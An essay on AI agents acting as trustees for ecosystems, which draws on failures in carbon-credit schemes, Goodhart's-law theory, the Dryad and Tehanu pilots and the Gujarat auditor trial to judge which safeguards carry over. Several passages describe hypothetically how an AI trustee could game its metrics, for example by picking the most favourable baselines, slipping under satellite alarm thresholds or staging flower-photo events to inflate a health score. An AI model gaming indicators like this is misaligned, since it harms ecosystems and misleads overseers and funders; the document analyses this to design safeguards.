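# Safeguards from conservation finance for AI trustees of ecosystems

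## What an AI trustee for nature is, and how payments for nature have gone wrong

An AI trustee for nature is an AI agent whose task is to act for an ecosystem or species that cannot instruct it. It might manage a budget for a wetland, argue a river's case in a planning dispute, or decide which part of a forest to restore next. The idea draws on the legal movement that gives rivers and forests rights, with guardians to speak for them. It also raises a problem that people who pay for nature protection have faced for decades. They cannot pay for "a healthy forest" directly, so they pay for something they can measure, and that measurement can improve even if the forest's health does not.

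Because nature cannot speak for itself, the legal movement has a guardian speak on its behalf, which SOAS's *Representing Rights of Nature* (2024) calls the representative model. *Who is entitled to speak for nature* (Gurman and Kieser, 2025) follows the scholar John O'Neill in holding that others can represent inarticulate beings only by proxy, and that a proxy's authority rests on claims to knowledge combined with care. But human proxies have their own interests, and it is hard to tell how faithfully they represent a forest. For that reason, Korecki (2024), in *Biospheric AI*, suggested using language models as proxies. A model with access to a country's laws and to data on the state of a natural area could represent that area in legal disputes. Korecki is much more wary of AI that tries to optimize nature, because people understand ecosystems poorly and a plan that helps one species survive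 can harm another. A trustee that spends money and chooses between plans is optimizing in this sense.

An ordinary agent has a principal who can object, as when a client tells a lawyer to change course or shareholders sack a manager. A forest cannot instruct, correct or dismiss its trustee. It changes in response to what the trustee does, but people have to decide which changes to measure and which count as good. How well the trustee serves the forest therefore depends on its objective, meaning whatever people train, score or instruct it to achieve.

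In practice, an objective relies on indicators, which are measured quantities used to represent the state of nature, such as canopy cover or a species count. Gaming means raising an indicator without the improvement it is supposed to reflect. A trustee can do this without malice. For example, if its objective is to increase canopy cover, and a eucalyptus plantation does that faster than native woodland, then planting eucalyptus meets the objective.

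### Credits, offsets and baselines

Conservation finance means schemes that pay for nature protection. The simplest is a direct payment, in which a government or charity pays a landowner to keep trees standing. Other schemes issue credits, which are tradable certificates for a unit of claimed benefit. A forest carbon credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project has removed from the air or kept out of it. An offset is a gain in one place that a buyer uses to make up for damage in another. Companies buy many forest credits on the voluntary carbon market, where no law requires them to buy. Projects in this market that avoid deforestation are generally called REDD+ projects.

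The benefit behind a credit is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the project. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so the project's developer estimates one, called the baseline. Suppose a developer forecasts the loss of 500 hectares of forest and only 100 hectares are lost. The project earns credit for saving 400. If the forest would have lost only 150 hectares without the project, the project saved 50 and the scheme has over-credited it eightfold. This can happen even if the developer measures the surviving forest accurately, because the error is in the baseline.

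*Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (West, Alford-Jones and colleagues, 2025) reviews how such projects fail. Four of these failures recur across conservation finance.

Baselines favor the seller because a project can claim more credits when it forecasts greater forest loss without the project, and the rules have historically given developers a lot of freedom in choosing how to forecast. In a study of 66 project units, which Rebecca Owen described in Eos in 2025, researchers could match only 13.2% of reported credits to forest that the projects had preserved.

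Project developers hire and pay the auditors who verify their claims, and an auditor who refuses certification may suffer for it. Even a strict auditor verifies only that a project followed the standard, and the standard itself may be bad.

Fire or renewed clearing can reverse a project's gains by releasing the stored carbon, either during the project or after it ends, when nobody remains accountable. West and colleagues compare the buyer to someone renting an emission reduction.

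Schemes treat unlike things as interchangeable. A tonne of carbon in a new plantation earns the same credit as a tonne in an old forest, although plantations and old forests support very different wildlife. In the worst cases, tree planting destroys native grassland but still counts as a gain in the carbon accounts.

Designers of these schemes have responded with safeguards, which are rules meant to prevent gaming or limit its harm. Six matter most for an AI trustee: independent monitoring, payment for results, permanence requirements, rules against exchanging one habitat for a different kind or trading away an irreplaceable one, many indicators, and a human veto.

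### The scored party and the paying party

An AI trustee can stand on either side of a payment, and the same safeguard does different work on each side.

The trustee is in the same position as a seller of credits, because its reward in training, its rating or next year's budget depends on a measurement of the ecosystem. Like a seller, it could game its score by favouring a pessimistic baseline, concentrating its work where the sensors are, or pushing damage outside the measured area. In forest projects this displacement is called leakage. For example, loggers who lose access to one forest move to another. Sellers tend to play leakage down. A review that West and colleagues cite found that 75 projects deducted on average 2.6% for activities that moved elsewhere and 4.4% for effects through markets, while a separate study of the forest sector put average leakage at 39.6%.

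When the trustee is the paying party, it holds the money and hires people, who may game it. Dryad, an AI agent that tends nine vacant lots in Detroit, is a paying party and releases payment only after a job is verified. The agent behind the digital wallets for Rwanda's gorillas is also a paying party. A contractor might photograph the one tidy corner of a badly cleared lot. The trustee's ability helps nature here, since an agent that can compare thousands of photographs may be harder to fool than a busy official.

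Independent monitoring should work differently depending on whether the trustee is being scored or is paying contractors. When the trustee is scored, it should not choose the monitor, pay the monitor or process the raw data. When it pays contractors, it uses monitoring to check their work and needs close access to the data. Permanence rules also depend on the trustee's role. They delay its score until a gain has lasted, or let it hold back part of a contractor's fee. A human veto can stop a bad plan by the trustee but will not catch a contractor's false photograph unless the human also looks at the lot.

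A trustee in both positions at once has a conflict of interest. Suppose funders judge it by the number of verified jobs, and it does the verifying. A lenient check then benefits both the contractor, who gets paid, and the trustee, whose score goes up. Their relationship is like that between a developer and an auditor, with the AI trustee as the auditor.

### Why a stronger search makes gaming worse

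A firm that wants a flattering result might try a handful of forecasting models, but a capable optimizer (an agent that searches many plans and finds ones its designers did not foresee) can try thousands. A small calculation shows how this affects the gap between measured and real results.

In a simple model, each plan's score is its true value plus an error. The two are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores therefore have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The trustee scores a set of plans and adopts the one with the highest score. The best of 10 normal draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 lies 3.24 above it, so the winning score averages about 2.2 with 10 plans and 4.6 with 1,000. Because value and error vary equally, each contributes half of the winning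 score on average.

| Plans compared | Winning score | True value | Error | Net result if the score offsets equal damage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | −2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | −3.4 |

(The figures are averages, with rounding.)

Going from 10 plans to 1,000 doubles both the exaggeration and the true value. If people use the score only to choose between plans, more search is good for the ecosystem here, even though the chosen plan always delivers only half the gain its score predicts. But with offsets, more search does harm even when errors are as well behaved as this, because buyers rely on the number itself. A buyer who sees 4.6 units of gain may do 4.6 units of damage in exchange, which leaves nature 2.3 units worse off.

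The figure of one half depends on assuming that the error and the true value have the same spread. If the error's standard deviation is twice that of the true value, error makes up four fifths of any high score. The best of 1,000 plans then scores about 7.2, of which 1.4 is true value.

### When errors have heavy tails

Assuming a normal distribution is optimistic because extreme values are so rare under it. According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the forum post that grew into a paper on this problem, fewer than 1% of draws at least 4 standard deviations above the mean reach 5. Very large errors are therefore so improbable that a high score most likely comes from some error together with some real value. If the chance of an error larger than x instead shrinks like 1/x², 64% of the errors that exceed 4 also exceed 5, and a huge score most likely comes from a huge error.

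Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what follows. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Write V for true value and X for error, and look only at plans whose score X + V exceeds a threshold t. Suppose V and X are independent, X has a heavy tail of a slightly stricter kind, and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter. Then as t rises,

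E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V].

This means that the plans with the highest scores are on average no better than plans picked at random, because the selection has only favored large errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, average true value instead rises without bound as the threshold rises.

As a crude example, suppose the score measures true value perfectly, except that one plan in 500 contains a loophole that adds 10 points to its score. In a search of 10 plans, there is a 2% chance that at least one has the loophole, and the winner has an average score of 1.7 and an average true value of 1.5. In a search of 1,000 plans, the chance is 86%, and a plan with the loophole almost always wins if there is one. The winner's average score rises to 9.5, while its average true value falls to 0.9. If this were the only loophole, a still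 larger search would raise true value again by finding the best plan among those with the loophole, but under a heavy tail there is always a bigger loophole to find.

In this theorem, a "catastrophic" result is one that is no better than chance. One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected that this is hardly a catastrophe, since chance is where one started. The reply was that if error and true value are independent, the average outcome cannot fall below that level, and that worse outcomes require some link between the two. Such a link is easy to imagine for ecosystems. Replacing a native grassland with a plantation, for example, scores well on carbon and destroys the grassland.

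*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows how much the link between error and true value matters by dropping the assumption that they are independent. In its heavy-tailed example, large errors tend to accompany low true value, and harder selection drives true value to its minimum. In the normal case, raising a high threshold by one point adds (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) points of true value. Here a is the variance of true value, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance, which is negative when errors tend to be high where value is low. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the fraction is one half, as in the table. The paper assumes that true value varies more than error does, which keeps the fraction positive. Without that assumption, it can be negative. At a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 it is −0.25, so the ecosystem loses a quarter of a point of true value for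 every extra point of score, even though neither distribution is heavy-tailed.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) offers a rough guide to how selective one can safely be. It concludes that, when errors have thick tails, keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than √(ρ⁻² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal. At a correlation of 0.99, which few ecological indicators are likely to reach, this means keeping at least the top 14%. Keeping only the best of 1,000 would require a correlation of about 0.9999995.

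Searching through more options can also help at first and then hurt. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses language models that generate many answers and keep the highest-scoring one. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores are more spread out, accuracy rises over small searches and falls towards zero over very large ones. The same would hold for genuine and sham restoration plans. Under the same rules, a larger search could improve the choice of a firm that compares ten proposals but worsen that of an optimizer that compares a million.

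It is less clear how often real errors behave this badly. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and found score distributions mostly consistent with light tails. Yet earlier experiments had shown true quality falling when such scores were heavily optimized, and they suspect that dependence between error and value explains the difference. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases where true reward peaks and then declines as the search widens, declines from the start, or dips and later recovers. The distribution of errors in canopy cover or species counts has to be established from data. Ordinary measurement noise may well be close to normal, but a wide search is good at finding a different kind of error, such as a plantation that passes for forest or a false sensor feed.

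Capping the score limits how much a trustee can gain from any single loophole, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. But the trustee then has no reason to pursue a real gain above the cap or avoid a real loss below the floor. Leaving things out of the objective also has a drawback, since Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain assumptions, an optimizer sacrifices whatever is omitted.

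### Three questions for each safeguard

A safeguard transfers if it still does its job when the party it restrains is an AI trustee. Three questions help to settle whether it does:

- Which failure did the safeguard answer?
- Does an AI trustee have that failure?
- Does the safeguard survive a party that searches harder than a firm or landowner?

The answer to the second question can rule out a safeguard or change its purpose. An auditor may be lenient with a developer for fear of losing the next contract. This fear doesn't apply to monitoring software, but the software may be just as lenient if its training rewarded agreement with the trustee's reports.

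The arithmetic above applies to the third question. Suppose a rule lets a project choose its baseline from a list of approved forecasting methods. If a developer tries three methods and submits the most favourable result, the exaggeration is modest and an auditor might tolerate it. A trustee could run every approved method with every permitted reference region and span of years, then submit the most favourable of several thousand results while still complying with the rule.

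## Two AI agents that already act for nature: a Detroit prairie and Rwanda's gorillas

The idea of software managing land for the land's own benefit began as an art project. In May 2016, *terra0*, by Seidler, Kolling and Hampshire, proposed a forest that would sell licenses to log its own trees and use the income to buy itself. The founders would buy the land and sign it over to a software contract on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single party can rewrite. In return they would receive tokens representing the forest's debt to them. Every six months a program would use satellite pictures to estimate the number, age and condition of the trees, then calculate how much wood the contract could sell while keeping the tree population constant. Once the forest had bought back all the tokens, nobody else would have a stake in it.

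That was the simplest version, with fixed rules. In a more capable version, the contract would work out which trees were most profitable and sell or grow only those. The forest would become a plantation, and the cap on logging would not prevent this, because a plantation can hold as many trees as a mixed wood. Seidler and colleagues treated this version as a step toward full autonomy, and they wanted the forest to be free of direct outside influence. *The New Autonomous Forest Experiment on Ethereum* (Peaster, 2025) introduced cryptocurrency readers to terra0's later project, Autonomous Forest, which gives people a role again. According to the LAS Art Foundation, a community council makes the decisions, and the board of an association carries them out if they fit the project's principles and the law.

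### Dryad's daily loop

Dryad, the agent for nine vacant lots in Detroit, takes its inspiration from terra0. Its developers built it for a hackathon in March 2026, and the Dryad code repository names Nick George as its steward. The lots cover 0.68 acres of a former lake bed that once supported oak savanna and wet prairie, and less than 1% of that wet prairie survives. Dryad's *The Forest That Owns Itself*, the project's documentation, sets out a loop that runs every 24 hours:

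1. Volunteers photograph plants on the lots with iNaturalist, an app in which software suggests the species and other users confirm it.
2. Dryad collects the records that fall inside a rectangle around the lots and compares them with a watchlist of invasive plants.
3. It computes a health score from 0 to 100, using the ratio of native to invasive plants and the diversity of species. A language model then picks one of four actions: remove invasives, prepare the soil, plant natives or keep monitoring.
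4. If there is work to do, Dryad emails a contractor a work order with the task, the place and the budget.
5. The contractor uploads photographs from before and after the job, and software checks them.
6. If the photographs pass, Dryad pays in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, and writes a record of the job to a public blockchain.

According to Dryad's front page, the photo check requires location data that places the camera within about 100 meters of the lot, a recent photograph, and a vision model's detection of the expected signs of work. Those signs are cut stumps and cleared brush for invasive plant removal, and new growth at the right density for planting.

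Dryad can pay at most $50 per transaction and $200 per day, which is low for the work it has planned. Mulching the invasive trees on all nine lots should cost about $1,500, which would take 30 payments over eight days, so either the agent splits the bill or a person pays it. A second rule, stricter over the long run, is that Dryad is supposed to spend only the interest on its savings. The savings target of $23,625 would yield $945 a year at 4%. A contractor who fooled the photo check every day and collected the $200 limit would use up a year's interest in less than five days, but the savings would remain intact if the rule held.

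A satellite provides a separate check. Each week Dryad computes a vegetation index for every lot from the light that the ground reflects:

index = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared, so dense greenery raises the index toward 1. If the index for any lot falls by more than 0.15 in seven days, Dryad emails George to arrange a site visit.

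George also steps in when the treasury runs critically low, and for now people have to screen out bad contractors by hand. But no person has to approve a job or a payment before it goes through. The documentation describes the loop as having "no human bottleneck." In a planned second version, neighbors and active volunteers would vote on what to do with the land, with a 75% majority required for changes of use, and the agent would decide how to do it.

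### What has happened in Detroit

Most of this loop had yet to do any real work in spring 2026. The software was running and had begun collecting satellite images, and QuickNode's *Dryad* (2026) shows a public registry entry from March 23 for an agent of that name. But *Dryad* described the first contractor jobs as "the next step." The plan was to mulch the invasive trees that summer, then sow more than 25 prairie species and plant 300 saplings in the fall. *Dryad* also includes a mock-up of the agent's dashboard in 2029, showing the 23 completed jobs and 78 species that the developers hope for.

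It is also unclear who owns the land. The front page attributes the nine lots to a company that uses the agent to restore them. Dryad's *The maintenance layer Side Lot is missing*, a pitch to city officials, describes the agent as the owner. In the documentation, the $41,015 that the project needs to raise still includes $9,000 for buying the lots. Ownership matters because a company that owns the lots can dismiss a bad agent. If the agent's own treasury and contracts controlled the land, as in terra0, the neighbors might have nobody to appeal to.

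### How the score could rise without the prairie

Dryad ignores invasive plants beyond its boundary, on the grounds that they "are not our problem." The rule is understandable, since Dryad has no right to cut down plants on someone else's land. But its documentation also warns that a single tree of heaven, an invasive species common in Detroit, produces 300,000 seeds a year and can infest the surrounding blocks. Dryad could therefore clear the same lot repeatedly as a neighbor's tree reseeds it, and record a successful job each time.

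The rectangle in the documentation also includes land outside the lots. It covers roughly 2.2 acres, more than three times the area of the lots. Native flowers in a neighbor's garden inside the rectangle could therefore raise the score if someone photographs them.

The watchlist is also incomplete. Dryad's documentation names 13 invasive plants that threaten this kind of prairie, but the list in its code has only seven, leaving out autumn olive, multiflora rose and four others. If the code follows that list, a thicket of autumn olive wouldn't count against the lot where it grows, and might even help the lot by adding a species to the diversity count.

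A larger problem is that volunteers choose what to photograph, and people photograph flowers more readily than brush. Other users can confirm that a picture shows a purple coneflower, but that doesn't establish how common the plant is.

Here is an example with invented plant counts and an invented formula, since Dryad's documentation names the ingredients of the score but not their weights. Suppose that half the score comes from the share of records that are native, and the other half from the number of species recorded, with full marks for 20:

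score = 50 × (native records / all records) + 50 × (species recorded / 20)

In June, a few regular volunteers survey the lots. In September, Dryad holds an open day, and visitors walk along the sunny edge and photograph whatever is in bloom. Nobody has removed or planted anything between the two events.

| | June | September |
|---|---|---|
| Native plants actually on the lots | 100 | 100 |
| Invasive plants actually on the lots | 900 | 900 |
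| Native records | 16 | 48 |
| Invasive records | 24 | 12 |
| Species recorded | 10 | 16 |
| Health score | 45 | 80 |

The score jumps by 35 points although the lots are still 90% invasive. A full count would have given them 5 of the 50 points for native plants in both months. Given a score of 80, the language model might well choose to keep monitoring, which would leave the thicket in place.

No one has gamed Dryad's score. Dryad uses it to choose actions, and there is no sign that anyone trains the agent to raise it. But if funders began to judge Dryad by its score, or developers trained a successor on it, a capable optimizer would soon learn that inviting people to photograph flowers raises the score with much less work than digging out buckthorn. It could choose the date of the open day, the route and the wording of the signs to raise the score, and all of this would look like good community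 work. The planned voting system would add to the problem, because ten verified plant records would earn a volunteer one vote, which rewards people for uploading many easy records.

### Greenness and photographs of work

The satellite data doesn't depend on volunteers, and it is the primary signal according to Dryad's front page. But the vegetation index measures how green a place is, so a thicket of invasive trees scores high. According to Dryad's own documentation, a satellite cannot distinguish the invasive tree of heaven from staghorn sumac, a native shrub.

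This means the right action could set off the alarm. The mulching planned for summer 2026 should do so, because it would remove most of the greenery from the lots within days. That is harmless as long as George knows about the job. But a trustee that lost points for every alarm would have a reason to leave the thicket alone. It could also learn to stay under the threshold. If the index fell by 0.1 a week for four weeks, the lot would lose 0.4 without triggering the alarm.

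Over decades, a greenness measure could even reward the loss of the prairie. Without mowing or fire, this kind of prairie turns into closed forest within 20 to 40 years. An agent that stopped mowing would save money, and its satellite greenness readings could stay high or improve as trees replaced the prairie.

The images are also coarse for such small lots. Each pixel covers 10 by 10 meters, while a lot is about 9 meters wide and has the area of roughly three pixels. Dryad's documentation lists about 12 pixels per lot, probably because the software cuts out a rectangle around each lot. Much of a lot's reading therefore comes from neighboring land.

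The photo check has a different weakness: it only tests whether a contractor did some work. The vision model looks for cut stumps, but tree of heaven resprouts aggressively when cut, so the documentation recommends herbicide. A contractor who only cuts the trees could pass the check, collect the fee and return next year for the same job. The 100-meter tolerance is longer than the row of lots, so a photograph of a cleared lot nearby might also pass.

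Even a genuine photograph cannot show that a prairie has recovered. Great Lakes Now's *Grassroots greenspace projects expand Detroit's open space network* (2023) quotes a person involved in the meadow at Detroit's Callahan Park, who says a meadow takes about three years to establish. Dryad pays for actions instead of outcomes, which is practical because few small contractors would wait three years for $50. But this leaves the agent with a record of completed jobs and little evidence of what grew afterward. In Dryad's mock-up, the health score rises from 31 to 42 between March and September 2026, before any of the sown prairie has come up, so it would presumably rise as much if none of the seed ever germinated.

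The blockchain does not help with any of this, because it makes a record very hard to alter later whether or not the record is true. Here the same agent hires the contractor, judges the photographs and writes the record.

### The gorillas' wallets

In Detroit, at least the goal is fairly clear, because nineteenth-century surveyors recorded what grew there. Tehanu, a foundation based in Rwanda, set out to discover what gorillas want and then pay people to provide it.

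The concept came from its chief executive, Jonathan Ledgard, a former correspondent for The Economist. In *Interspecies Money* (2021), he called for a central bank that would issue a digital currency for other species. Each animal, tree or group would have a digital identity and a wallet, and human and software proxies would express simple preferences on its behalf. Before paying for a service, the animal, tree or group would have to show its condition and whether it was receiving what it had already paid for.

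In the first trial, in August 2024, a family of mountain gorillas in Rwanda's Volcanoes National Park received an identity and a wallet. Brookings' *Interspecies money is here*, written by backers of the idea, reports that Tehanu acted as their trustee. Adastra, the technology firm that built the system, puts the family at 19 members, while The New Times' *Rwanda deploys AI to boost gorilla conservation* gives 20. Software recognized individual gorillas from their faces with 93% accuracy.

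Adastra used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, to infer the gorillas' interests. Adastra's *Tehanu Uses Generative AI to Redefine Conservation and Species Protection* (2025) describes how the model worked through academic papers, ranger reports and ecological data and ranked needs such as food, safety and health. This took the model 13 minutes, compared with 24 hours for human experts. The model put more weight on security and digestive health than the experts' studies had.

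Adastra first described these results as comparable in accuracy to experts' results. Seven months later, Adastra's *Gorillas with Digital Wallets* (2025) claimed that the AI was free of human bias and had therefore judged what matters most to the gorillas better than scientists had. This is hard to believe, because the model learned about gorillas from what scientists and rangers had written and could easily have absorbed their biases. Where its ranking differs from the experts', the difference alone doesn't show which is right. Finding out would take evidence from the gorillas themselves, such as a test of whether the model's ranking predicts their movements or health better than the experts' ranking does, using data that neither the model nor the experts had seen.

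### Who was paid, and who could object

Tehanu sent the money as mobile payments to rangers and residents near the park for tasks such as removing traps and monitoring habitat. ExplorersWeb's *Startup Uses AI to Give Animals Bank Accounts* reports that the funds came from existing conservation budgets. If so, the relevant comparison is with what the same money would have bought without the wallets, and Tehanu has not published one.

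Patrick McSharry, a member of Tehanu's team, told Finextra's *Creating green jobs through biodiversity conservation* that the platform rewards people "directly and immediately" for what they have done. Immediate payment helps people with little income, but some of the tasks are easy to game. Someone who earns money for each snare removed can set a snare and remove it. Tehanu also wants to pay people for photographs, sound recordings and sightings of wildlife, which may be bad for gorillas if crowds go looking for them. If the AI uses those records to decide what gorillas want, the payments will also affect its evidence.

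It is hard to see who could have objected on the gorillas' behalf to how their money was spent. Tehanu was the trustee, commissioned the model that inferred the gorillas' interests, and made the payments. The Rwandan government worked with Tehanu on the trial and could presumably have stopped it, but the published accounts describe no procedure for a ranger, vet or villager to challenge a particular decision. ExplorersWeb raised the question of accountability by quoting a 1979 IBM training manual, which argued that a computer must never make a management decision because it can never be held accountable.

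*Money as Memory* (Interspecies Internet, 2025) reports that the pilot showed wallets linked to gorillas "can make payments in line with AI-inferred gorilla interests." This result concerns the payment system; Tehanu's partners have published no figures on whether the gorillas met fewer snares, fell ill less often or lived longer. The family had three births during the study, but Rwanda's gorilla population was already growing by about 3% a year, so those births are not evidence that the payments helped the gorillas.

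In Brookings' op-ed, the backers acknowledge much of what is missing. They call for ways to prevent theft and settle ownership disputes, a robust process for choosing human trustees, and guardrails to make them act responsibly. The backers still hope to reach 100 species by 2030, and Tehanu plans further pilots with elephants in India and ancient beech trees in Romania.

Tehanu had also not decided whether its platform should serve individuals, species or whole landscapes, its co-founder Tosca Tindall told Finextra. Treating one injured gorilla might be the best use of that gorilla's wallet, but spending the same money on patrols might protect more gorillas. A trustee serving the whole landscape might do neither if the forest's elephants or trees needed the money more. More data about gorillas would not settle the choice, because it depends on whose interests people want the trustee to serve.

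### Which safeguards these designs have

The table compares terra0's original plan, Dryad, and Tehanu's pilot against the six safeguards. "Partly" means the design has some element of the safeguard but leaves an obvious gap. Features that Dryad has only planned also count as "Partly".

| Safeguard | terra0 (2016 plan) | Dryad | Tehanu's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent monitoring | No. The forest's own program analyzes the satellite pictures. | Partly. Volunteers and a public satellite supply data, but the agent computes the score and checks its own contractors' work. | None published. |
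| Payment for results | No. It earns money by selling timber. | No. It pays for photographed work. | No. It pays for completed tasks. |
| Permanence | Partly. It limits logging to keep the tree population constant. | Partly. Savings should fund upkeep indefinitely, but contractors keep their fees if the prairie fails. | None published. |
| Like-for-like and irreplaceability rules | No. It may replace mixed woodland with profitable trees. | Partly. It aims to restore the site's original habitat, but no rule forbids a substitute. | None published. |
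| Many indicators | No. It looks only at the trees. | Partly. It combines plant records with greenness, and both can miss a thicket of invasive trees. | Partly. It draws on many kinds of data to choose tasks, but has published no measure of how the gorillas fared. |
| Human veto | No. The plan aims to exclude outside influence. | Partly. The steward can intervene, but nobody has to approve a job in advance. | None published. |

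## Independent monitoring: the Gujarat audit trial and the auditors of carbon credits

The program behind terra0's forest would have read its own satellite pictures, and Dryad checks the work of contractors it hires itself. An outside monitor could help, but in the roughly 20 years that carbon projects have had outside auditors, those auditors have approved many over-credited projects. A monitor's reliability seems to depend heavily on who chooses it, who pays it and whether anyone checks its work. The best evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

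### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant picks and pays its own audit firm. The firm's auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and send their report to the plant and the regulator.

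The court had set rules to keep the auditors honest. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off any auditor who filed a false report. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

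### What the trial changed

The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random (233 plants) for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and the rest kept the normal one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
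- Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same points. The colleges were not allowed to audit plants of this class, so they had no clients to please among them.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

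Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the normal system. This let the researchers compare the pollution auditors reported with what plants in both groups actually released.

### Truer reports and somewhat cleaner water

Under the normal system, auditors reported 93% of plants as meeting the legal limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot from boiler chimneys. In the rechecks, 59% of readings were over the limit. The auditors also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious, while only 19% of the rechecks fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

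The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not end them. For particulate matter, 39% of the auditors' readings still fell in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the rechecks.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more pollution at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, so the improvement cannot have come from better auditors choosing to join the new system.

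About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the normal one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the normal system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for more truthful auditing than for any particular fall in pollution.

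The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely moved. This fits how the regulator punished violations, because an honest report was unlikely to bring a severe penalty to a plant slightly over the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when its inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, compared with more than 70% when the reading was above ten times the limit.

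The researchers also tested whether more monitoring would work by itself. In some plants, retired officials raised the number of government inspections from about two to about four a year. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), reports, as a preliminary result, that the extra inspections produced more citations but did not significantly reduce pollution. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a sanction.

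### Why the four changes came as a package

Duflo and colleagues could not test each change separately because they had too few plants. They also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. Without rechecks, an auditor could simply keep a higher fee or return part of it to the plant in exchange for future work. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with rechecks. An auditor assigned at random would still invent readings if the fee did not cover the cost of taking them.

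Two results from the trial hint at the effects of the separate parts. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, reported pollution at the treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, although it had been falling until then. But the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so another change at the same time could have contributed. They also found tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at plants under the normal system after the colleges had rechecked one of their clients there.

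These hints don't settle which parts of the reform were necessary. Rechecks and a bonus might have achieved most of the improvement without random assignment, or random assignment and fair pay might have worked with far fewer rechecks. Two years is also a short time, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the recheckers might eventually collude with the auditors, in which case someone would have to check the recheckers' work too.

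### What India adopted

India has since written random assignment into national law. The Environment Audit Rules, issued on August 29, 2025, require that the assignment of auditors to projects "be done by a random assignment method" (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025, rule 13). The rules also bar auditors from having a financial interest in a project they audit and from checking their own earlier work.

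The rules omit most of the rest of the package. They leave the amount and method of payment to later guidelines, and they include no random rechecks or bonus for accuracy. Government inspectors will continue their own visits, and their findings generally prevail over an auditor's if the two conflict, but the inspectors don't have to revisit a random sample of audited sites.

The rules may leave a gap in random assignment, because they list among an auditor's tasks audits "upon assignment by the project proponent," the company that runs the project. It is unclear how this fits with rule 13. If companies can still assign some audits themselves, they can choose a lenient auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary from Law and Other Things, also warns that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

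By late May 2026 the scheme had not yet registered any auditors. On March 18 the ministry had put the National Productivity Council, a government body, in charge of certifying them, according to the council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*. Two months later, the council still described the application forms as "available soon." It had also posted draft guidelines online by accident and then told everyone to disregard them, according to its *Corrigendum*. India has therefore not yet decided whether to copy the fixed fees.

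### The auditors of carbon credits

Project developers choose and pay their own carbon auditors, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. In *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (2025), Cynthia Giles, a former senior official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, and Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argue that no auditor in this position can guarantee that credits are real.

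Researchers examined 95 forest-protection, rice-growing and cookstove projects that earlier research had found to be badly over-credited. All were registered with Verra, the largest registry for voluntary carbon credits. The main result was that 21 of 33 Verra-approved auditors had taken part in at least one of 305 audits of these projects, according to the researchers' replies to critics, which REDD-Monitor reprinted in *Caveat emptor*. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) gives the same result as 64% of the auditors still active in December 2024.

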